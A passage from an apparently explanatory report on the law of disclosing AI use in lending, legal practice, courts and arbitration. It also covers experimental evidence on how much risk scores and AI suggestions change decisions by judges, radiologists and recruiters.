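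More complex models make the choice harder because their factors may not have separate points. For example, a model might subtract 30 points only when an applicant has both a short credit history and high card use. Fixing either problem would remove the whole penalty, so the lender has to decide how to divide the 30 points between them before it can say which mattered more.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

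The CFPB addressed this difficulty in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), held lenders to the same duty to give specific reasons for credit decisions, however complex their algorithms were. An article on JD Supra explained at the time that lenders should understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and that using another company's model is no excuse.

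The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), addressed the checklist of common reasons in the sample forms attached to Regulation B. It said that lenders using AI or complex models could rely on the checklist only if the listed reasons were the real ones. If a model had marked an applicant down for where she shopped, for example, the lender couldn't just tick the nearest box on the form.

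In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when it reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back its enforcement, and it argued that nobody could have relied heavily on guidance that wasn't binding. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it won't prioritize action against companies that depart from the guidance in the meantime.

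Withdrawing the circulars didn't change the underlying duty, because they only interpreted Regulation B. The official commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, including ones that look odd. A lender that ticks an inaccurate box is therefore still breaking the rule, but the explicit warning about AI is gone and the lender has less reason to fear the CFPB. State authorities and other federal regulators can also take action against many lenders.

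The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the section on reasons. The rule mainly concerns discrimination. It states that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without intent to discriminate. It took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, an American consumer law centre that opposes the change.

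This may make the reasons less useful to some borrowers, even though the letters stay the same. Suppose a refusal letter lists a factor that a model applies to everyone but that rules out far more Black applicants than white ones. Before July, a Black applicant could have used the letter to start a disparate-impact complaint under ECOA. On the CFPB's new reading, she would need evidence that the lender chose or applied the factor to disadvantage Black applicants.

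### Reasons without AI, or AI without reasons

If a refusal letter gives missed payments on existing debts as the reason, a borrower who has never missed a payment can see at once that something is wrong. If the information came from a credit agency, the FCRA notice also tells her whom to contact. A letter stating only that an AI system contributed to the decision would not let her tell whether anything was wrong.

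Reasons can reveal mistakes that only software would make. If a program misreads a payslip and records an income of $2,500 a month instead of $5,200, a letter citing insufficient income will puzzle the applicant into calling the bank. She can notice the mistake without knowing that a program read the payslip. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender doesn't satisfy its duty to give reasons by telling an applicant that it used a credit report in refusing her, so telling her that it used AI presumably wouldn't either.

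But some problems don't show up in a list of factors. A stated reason can be accurate even though the model gave it far too much weight, and the borrower can't tell because the lender needn't explain how a factor affected the decision. Or a loan officer may have refused a borrower mostly because of an AI score, then found enough in her file to justify the refusal. The letter would describe a real weakness in the file, and she would reasonably assume that a person had weighed it. If she knew about the score, she could ask for a review by an officer who hasn't seen it.

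Applicants also receive reasons too late to use them in deciding where to apply, and the reasons can leave out software they would have objected to. The mortgage applicant whose lender rated her honesty from her face could receive a truthful letter saying that she earned too little and learn nothing about the rating.

After a refusal, reasons alone will usually help an applicant more than a mention of AI alone, but a letter can easily contain both. The worry about junk mail is weaker here because the lender has to write to the applicant anyway.

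Colorado's AI Act requires companies to describe the technology's role after an adverse decision. The state has adopted its rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Lenders may be able to disclose less because the Act sometimes accepts federal credit notices in place of its own, and those needn't mention AI. They might also argue that federal law overrides the state's requirements where a score comes from a credit report. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) interprets the FCRA as generally displacing state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. It's uncertain whether a court would extend that interpretation to a law about automated decisions.

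## When lawyers and judges must disclose AI use

Unlike a lender, a lawyer works for the person her decisions affect, and professional rules already require her to keep her client informed and consult him about how she runs his case. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states follow in some form, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how those duties apply when lawyers use generative AI. ABA opinions are persuasive but don't bind state bars or courts, as the law firm Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out.

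### What a lawyer must tell a client

Opinion 512 doesn't require lawyers to disclose every use of AI. A lawyer must raise the subject without being asked if:

- the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, for example because she relies on it to predict the result of a lawsuit or to choose a jury
- she wants to enter information about the case into a tool that might reveal it to others, which requires the client's informed consent
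- using the tool affects what she charges or whether the fee is reasonable

She must also answer truthfully if the client asks whether she used AI.

Only the rule about significant decisions depends on influence. The ABA justifies it by saying that a client would want to know whether his lawyer is using her own judgment or deferring to a machine. So the opinion defends a contribution test on the grounds of materiality to the recipient. But this reason covers fewer cases than the rule does. A lawyer who gives a prediction sensible weight among other factors isn't deferring to it, but it has still influenced her advice, so the rule, read literally, requires her to consult the client.

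The duty about confidential information applies even if the output is useless, because the risk comes from what the lawyer types in. Florida's bar had recommended informed consent in such cases before the ABA's opinion. The duty about fees mostly affects lawyers who bill by the hour. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes using software to draft a document that used to take her three hours, she can charge for the 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours she saved.

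State bars have since given different advice on when lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI. In November 2024 North Carolina's bar advised that lawyers needn't disclose AI use for ordinary tasks such as legal research. But it compared delegating substantive work to AI with outsourcing it to a nonlawyer, which requires the client's informed consent in advance. Because this test depends on the kind of task, a lawyer might need consent for an AI-drafted argument on a minor point that influences no significant decision. Virginia's bar says lawyers have no automatic duty to tell clients, and that whether they must do so depends on the circumstances, including any agreement with the client and the risk to confidential information.

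### Research and a settlement estimate

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool for cases on a filing deadline, without entering anything about her client, and it returns the three cases she already had. Under the ABA's opinion, she needn't tell the client about the tool unless she wants to bill for it. North Carolina's guidance leads to the same result.

A lawyer has to consult her client about an AI tool if its output changes her advice on a decision that is his to make, such as whether to settle. For example, an injured worker would receive $600,000 if he won his case, and his employer offers $200,000 to settle. His lawyer estimates his chance of winning at 40%, which makes the claim worth 0.40 × $600,000 = $240,000, ignoring costs and delay, so she would advise him to refuse. Then a generative AI tool estimates the chance at 30%, which lowers the claim's value to $180,000, and she advises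 him to accept. If she tells him that the lower figure came from the tool, he can ask whether it accounts for the witness who came forward last week.

If the tool had also estimated 40%, the lawyer's advice would have stayed the same. She still should have consulted the client if she planned to rely on the estimate, because she couldn't know in advance what it would be. She has a better argument for not telling the client if she had already given her advice and ran the tool only as a check, much as the recruiter saw Chloe's label after deciding. Even then, the matching estimate might make her press the advice harder.

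### Declarations in court papers

Courts care about lawyers' AI use because AI tools sometimes invent legal cases. Some require a declaration when AI wrote part of a document, while others only require the document to be accurate.

The Federal Court of Canada has required declarations of AI use since December 2023. The current version of the rule, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires the first paragraph of a document prepared for a case to disclose any content that AI generated directly, a role the court compares to a co-author's. Nobody has to declare AI use if the AI only suggested changes to a human's draft and a human considered the suggestions and made the changes.

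The court applies the rule to lawyers and to people representing themselves. Only lawyers already owe the court professional duties, but the judges thought it unfair to impose an AI rule only on people without a lawyer. They also promised not to hold a declaration against anyone.

This is a test of authorship, and it can give odd results when used to measure influence. For example, a lawyer must declare an AI-written summary of undisputed facts, but she probably doesn't have to declare an argument that AI suggested and she wrote up in her own words, even if it wins the case.

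The Canadian lawyer Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no convincing reason to require a declaration once a human has verified the content. One answer is that the judge and the other side can't see whether anyone verified it, and a declaration helps them decide what to check more closely. But this helps only if careless users declare too. Ten months after the Federal Court's disclosure rule began, the court posted YouTube videos of judges explaining how to comply, in response to lawyers and litigants who weren't disclosing, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*.

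American courts disagree about whether lawyers must disclose AI use. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in June 2024, reasoning that existing rules already make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The federal trial court for northern Texas nonetheless adopted a local rule requiring lawyers to disclose generative AI use on a brief's first page. A lawyer in Dallas could therefore have to disclose AI use in the trial court but not on appeal.

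Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took the accuracy approach in March 2026 when it fined two lawyers over at least two dozen invented citations. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the judges held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, whether it came from AI or "any other source". This rule targets false citations without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI-generated. But if a document's citations are all real, the other side learns nothing from the rule about AI's role in it.

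In England, too, lawyers have a strict personal duty to verify what AI gives them, but a different rule may soon apply to evidence. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026). An English judge has since told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). There is a good case for treating evidence differently, because anyone with a legal database can check a citation, but nobody can look up whether a sentence in a witness statement came from the witness's memory or from software that made her account more fluent.

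### The risk score in Loomis's file

The best-known American ruling on a judge's use of an algorithm is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three of its scales.

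The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing a sentence. The judge told Loomis that he was "high risk to the community" according to COMPAS, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

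Loomis knew about his COMPAS scores, which is notice that most applicants and patients don't get. But he couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed the information about him, because its developer treated that as a trade secret. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that using a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat a score as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether the offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

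Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for decisions by the prison service, not for sentencing

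The court allowed these warnings to be updated as research develops. They are addressed to the judge, so they protect the defendant only if they make the judge more careful. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her own court hadn't understood COMPAS and had refused to let the tool's developer file a brief explaining it.

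### What "not determinative" excludes

Suppose a judge has read an offender's file and is evenly split between probation and prison. She chooses prison because the score is high. If "determinative" means that the score made the difference, she has broken the rule. If it means that she couldn't have justified the sentence without the score, she hasn't, because the file alone supports either choice.

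The Wisconsin justices relied on evidence of both kinds. They noted that the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record supported the sentence, and that the trial judge later said it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. They didn't explain what would have happened if he had said that the score changed the sentence.

The stricter meaning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the ruling. The justices approved of using scores to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, and a score can't do that without changing some outcomes. So the rule most plausibly forbids only a sentence that has no adequate support apart from the score. That would leave judges free to let scores decide close cases, where the scores are most likely to matter. In the Safeco case, by contrast, a customer was entitled to notice if a credit report changed the outcome.

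Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" a score, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. These are two states of mind that could lead to the same sentence and transcript. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that the limit would change much, because a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

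The trial judge's statement that COMPAS made no difference is also weak evidence. He made it while defending a sentence he had already imposed, and he had told Loomis about the score at the sentencing. He may have been right, but he could not check by sentencing Loomis again without having seen the score. Experiments on judges shown risk scores can test such claims better than a judge's memory.

### When judges use AI themselves

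When a judge uses a chatbot in her office, the parties get no record of it, whereas both sides can read the report that contains a COMPAS score. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Because only 22% responded, the figures could be well off for judges as a whole, but they suggest that AI use in judges' offices is no longer unusual.

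No general rule requires these judges to tell the parties. In July 2025, the federal courts issued interim guidance to judges and staff, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends checking everything AI produces. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom. According to a Reuters story relayed in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), the courts still hadn't published the guidance itself by September 2026, when the judge leading their AI task force said more might follow within a year.

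Some state courts go a little further. A model policy from California Courts (2025) calls for a label on written or visual work for the public if AI generated a substantial portion of it. Like the Canadian test, this one is based on authorship, but it has a higher threshold. A separate state standard covers judges' own use of AI.

The letter to the Senate followed two cases in which federal judges issued rulings with serious errors and then replaced them. In October 2025, in answer to a senator's inquiry, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft the rulings, which misidentified people and misquoted state law. Murph (2026) writes in *Guardrails First* that both judges said the drafts had skipped their usual review. Two months earlier, Wingate had declined to explain his errors, according to a Reuters report cited in *A Code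 of Artificial Conduct*.

In England and Wales, a position statement from October 2026 allows AI to support the work of the courts but not to replace judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Under guidance first issued in 2023, judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The guidance takes a similar approach to lawyers who use AI responsibly, so English courts treat judges and lawyers more alike than the Federal Court of Canada does.

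### Challenges to arbitrators

Arbitrators are private decision-makers chosen by the parties, and courts rarely overturn their decisions. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company asked a federal court in California to overturn one in April 2025, claiming that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page decision 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and it allegedly contained facts that weren't in the record. He had also mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing.

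Part of the customer's evidence was a ChatGPT response saying the decision was probably AI-generated, which is close to worthless because chatbots can't reliably recognise AI-written text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) also treats this evidence as weak. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether undisclosed AI use could invalidate an award.

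In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). A Montreal care home had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator rejected the claim because it came too late, relying only on legal sources that did not exist.

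The ruling doesn't create a duty to disclose. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and reliable AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning. He suggested that an award might survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court would have to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award. The parties can't argue either point unless they know the arbitrator used AI.

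The arbitrator's account, which Mayer Brown quotes from a trade publication, shows how uncertain that effect can be. He said he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If so, the AI contributed nothing to his conclusion, and "delegated" is a strong word for what he did. Sheehan's better reason is that an arbitrator who had looked for real cases might have found some that made him reconsider. The invented cases may therefore have affected the outcome by replacing that search.

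The invented cases also made the AI use easy to detect. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect it without such glaring mistakes. An arbitrator who let AI decide the case but checked every citation would probably go unnoticed, although he would have delegated far more to AI.

### Why courts ask more of lawyers than of judges

A Federal Court of Canada notice requires lawyers to declare even a single AI-written paragraph, but it commits the court only to consulting the public before using AI to make decisions. In American federal courts, lawyers may have to disclose their use of AI, while judges need only consider disclosing theirs.

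One argument for this difference is that it protects judicial independence. Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out ideas and change their minds without pressure from either side. If a losing party could demand to know what a judge had asked a chatbot, appeals might become inquiries into her thinking. Judges also don't disclose which paragraphs a law clerk drafted. But a judge could state that she used a tool, and for what, without revealing her prompts. Confidentiality can also be a reason not to use AI, since Sheehan warned that entering case information into a tool may breach the secrecy of deliberations.

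Judges also give reasons in public, and an appeal court can assess those reasons whoever drafted them. This is a good answer to worries about invented citations, which anyone can look up, but it is less convincing if AI wrote the reasoning. Sheehan quoted an earlier Quebec ruling that a judge often discovers her first impression was wrong only when she tries to write down the reasons for it. If software writes fluent reasons for that impression, she may never discover the mistake, and the published text will not show that she didn't work through the reasons herself.

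The consequences of an error are another reason to ask more of judges than of lawyers. An opponent and a judge have a chance to catch a lawyer's false citation before it affects a ruling, but a ruling based on a judge's false citation binds the parties until someone corrects it. Litigants also usually can't replace their judge the way a client can replace a lawyer.

Both arguments for silence are weaker for arbitrators, because their awards are often confidential and hard to appeal. However, the parties can agree on rules about AI before the case begins, as Mayer Brown recommends. When the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in 2025, it required the parties' consent and human review of each decision.

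Judges have little reason to disclose their use of AI when the AI only corrects grammar or finds statutes, but much more reason when it assesses a party. Loomis could challenge his score because it was in a report his lawyer had read. If a federal judge privately asked a chatbot how likely a defendant was to reoffend, the interim guidance would caution her against delegating the decision, but she could still choose not to tell the defendant she had asked.

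## Whether the legal tests track actual influence

The judge who sentenced Loomis had no way to check his own claim that COMPAS made no difference, and the same is true of any claim about whether an output changed the decision about one defendant or job applicant. But researchers can estimate how often outputs change decisions across many people. They can then test whether the features that laws treat as signs of independence, such as a reviewer's authority to overrule the tool, are associated with less influence.

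### Two decisions, only one of them visible

Statisticians write D(1) for the decision someone makes after seeing an output and D(0) for the decision they would have made on the same case without it. The output's influence is the difference between the two. In a bail case, suppose 1 means that the judge requires a cash deposit and 0 means that she releases the defendant without one. If D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0, the defendant has to pay because of the output. If both are 1, the output made no difference to the decision, even if the judge read it and quoted it in court.

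A hearing shows what the judge decided with the tool's output or without it, but never both. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a risk assessment in 948 randomly chosen bail hearings and none in another 943. The two groups of defendants should therefore be alike on average, so any difference in the decisions that is too large to be chance must come from the assessment. The tool applies a fixed formula to a defendant's age and criminal record, then recommends cash bail or release without a deposit. It is much simpler than current AI, so the trial is better evidence about how to measure influence than about how judges would respond to a newer system.

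*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, so the method is practical even in working courts. An employer could use the same method by hiding its own tool's labels from recruiters for a random tenth of applicants.

Some systems already hide part of their output selectively. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines designs that withhold a prediction from the human when the model's confidence in it is low. Comparing those cases with the rest wouldn't measure the prediction's influence, because the two groups differ in more than whether the human saw a prediction. Sargeant and colleagues add that this withholding could be unlawful discrimination in Britain if confidence is low more often for under-represented groups. Choosing the cases at random avoids both problems.

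Where nobody has run a lottery, researchers have tried to approximate one by comparing cases on either side of a score's cut-off, or courts that adopted a tool at different times. Ben-Michael and colleagues place studies by Albright and by Stevenson and Doleac in this group. These comparisons can mislead if the cases also differed in some other way.

Proving automation bias usually requires knowing which decision was right, because following good advice isn't a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many decisions it is difficult or even impossible to establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. Measuring influence doesn't require knowing the right decision, so a law that depends on influence is easier to test than one that depends on bias.

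### How far a judgment moves

When a judgment is a number, researchers can also measure how far someone moved towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

A landlord who would normally charge a $1,500 deposit sees a recommendation of $2,500 and settles on $2,000. His weight of advice is (2,000 − 1,500) ÷ (2,500 − 1,500) = 0.5, so he moved halfway to the recommendation. A weight of 0 would mean that he ignored the recommendation, 1 that he adopted it, and a negative weight that he moved away from it.

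The weight-of-advice formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial judgment, because it then divides by zero. If a lawyer puts her client's chances at 40% and her AI tool then gives the same estimate, the formula can't measure the tool's influence, though the matching estimate may have made her more confident. The formula also requires a recorded initial judgment, which most offices never collect.

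Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected such judgments from 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays, gave the probability of various abnormalities, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw an AI system's probabilities. The system, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

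Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the average gap between it and the radiologist's estimate by 18.3%. That corresponds to an average weight of advice of roughly 0.18, if radiologists always moved towards the AI and never past it. (The average gives more weight to cases where the two started far apart.)

The researchers also estimated how radiologists combined their own reading with the AI's evidence. They used the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. Someone who made full use of both would give each a weight of 1.

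Suppose the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's reading and strong enough to multiply the odds of disease by four. A radiologist who initially puts the probability of disease at 20% should move to 50%, but with the estimated weights she moves only to about 30%. For a second patient, she starts at 35% and moves to about 45%. If she recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above 40%, the AI changes her recommendation for the second patient but not the first, although she gave its evidence the same weight in both cases. The law would treat these patients differently if its test were whether the output affected the outcome, but alike if the test were whether the output was a factor in the decision.

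### Agreement is a poor measure of influence

Agreement between the tool and the human is much easier to record than either kind of influence, and Colorado's draft presumption depends partly on that agreement. A hypothetical case shows how far agreement and influence can differ.

Reviewers decide whether to accept or reject 100 applicants. They would agree with the tool on 80 applicants without seeing its output, and they agree on 90 when they see it. A test based on agreement flags all 90 decisions, but the increase of ten shows only that the tool changed at least ten decisions.

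The tool changed exactly ten decisions if seeing its output never pushed a reviewer away from it. But some reviewers may distrust the tool. If its output made them reverse five decisions on which they would otherwise have agreed with it, another 15 must have moved towards it to bring the number of agreements to 90, so it changed 20 in all. The most it could have changed is 30, if all 20 disagreements became agreements and ten agreements became disagreements. The agreement test would miss every decision that moved away from the tool.

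If the assumption holds, 80 of the 90 flagged applicants would have had the same result without the tool. The experiment can't identify the other ten, because it only compares totals.

In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of hearings where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and 75.5% of hearings where the judge had. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

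*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. The study analysed usable responses from 528 online participants, who had four minutes per job to pick three of five male candidates. Two White candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants chose first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs when the tool recommended only the non-White candidates.

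| Decisions | Agreement without seeing the output | Agreement after seeing it | Smallest share the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewers | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Bail in Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6% |
| Hiring, tool recommends only non-White candidates | 50.7% | 90.7% | 40% |

Agreement was almost the same in the invented case and the hiring experiment, but the tool changed at least four times as many decisions in the experiment. So a regulator can't tell from a high rate of agreement whether a tool is deciding cases or just matching what people would have done without it. The regulator would also need the figures in the first column, and an employer can't supply those if it always shows its recruiters the output.

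Comparing only overall outcomes can also miss a tool's influence. The Dane County judge required cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the assessment and 25.6% with it. The rates were similar because opposite effects on different defendants nearly cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of hearings after seeing the recommendation, compared with 43% otherwise. When the tool recommended release, the share required to pay fell from 15% to 11%.

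The influence may also differ between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data from a trial of the same tool, found little overall effect on decisions, but tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk ratings.

Researchers also sometimes confuse agreement with influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges who received the Dane County assessments followed them 70% of the time. In the trial's own table, the match rate of about 70% is for cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect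 suggestion. Some trainees would presumably have made the same mistake without the AI, so this rule overstates the effect unless the researchers subtract those cases.

### Authority to override

European, British and Californian law all include a test of whether the reviewer could have overruled the tool. A reviewer without that authority is plainly not exercising independent judgment. But the experiments suggest that having the authority is a poor indicator of how much the tool influences the reviewer. The Dane County judge and the participants in the hiring experiment were all free to disagree with their tools, but the effect was small on the judge's decisions and very large on the participants'.

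A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested authority with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

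About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The professionals often disregarded both tools. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the biased tool as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool.

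The tools still affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. So a tool can shift results for a whole group even when the people using it disagree with it nearly half the time. An organisation could cite thousands of overrides as proof of independent judgment while women were still missing out on jobs because of the tool. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

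Judges also often override risk scores, according to three studies reported in *Man and machine*. These include Stevenson and Doleac's work on a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify offenders who could avoid prison. The tool's influence on sentencing fell over time. This is evidence against the common fear that people defer more to a system as they get used to it, though it concerns one old tool in one state.

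The review concludes that such tools have a very modest effect at most and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. This conclusion needs care when applied to disclosure, because a tool can change decisions without improving them. The review calls the Dane County trial a null result because the assessments didn't reduce the judge's errors, despite the shifts in cash bail.

Overriding a tool doesn't guarantee a fairer or better decision either. When judges in Virginia departed from the recommendation, they were more lenient toward some offenders, depending on age, marital status and employment, but they tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. Another study in the review, by Angelova and colleagues, covered 62 judges. A minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they picked out relevant facts such as violent charges. Others gave too much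 weight to details that did little to predict misconduct, such as an out-of-state address.

None of these studies compared people who had authority to override with people who didn't, so the effect of authority is untested. Formal authority may also have little effect in an office that discourages its use. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

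### Training and expertise

Under the ICO's draft, California's regulations and Colorado's draft, reviewers should understand the tool or the subject. The evidence on whether such expertise helps comes mostly from radiology and is mixed.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

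| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in the table compare accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't directly measure influence as defined here, which would require a comparison with no suggestion. They may combine a gain from correct suggestions with a loss from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the suggestions were simulated, so the figures don't transfer directly to practice.

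In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The study had too few readers to establish that false alarms don't sway experts, and the experts could have changed some readings in each direction, leaving the total the same.

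Wilson and colleagues found that participants who had hired or managed people were about as susceptible as the rest, as were those who had heard of AI in hiring. Few participants were likely to be full-time recruiters, so this is weaker evidence about professionals, but the biased tool in the European study also shifted professionals' choices.

The AI Act requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. In that study, Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Everyone who used that tool got the warning, so we can't tell from the study whether the warning reduced the effect, only that it didn't remove it.

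Requiring reviewers to understand how a tool reached its result may not protect the people affected. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output, whether or not it was correct. Wilson and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though the effect depended largely on the type of explanation. Such a requirement may therefore reduce over-reliance in some offices and increase it in others.

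One kind of training showed some promise in the hiring experiment. Half of the participants first took a test that measures unconscious associations between race and social status, and they chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes up to 13% more often. However, the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant. The test also targets people's own prejudices, so it may not reduce their deference to a machine.

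### Access to the primary evidence

Whether the reviewer had the applicant's file open is a central part of most legal tests. Under one of the two standards Colorado proposed in August, an employer could rebut the presumption of influence partly by showing that a reviewer analysed other substantial information that supported the outcome.

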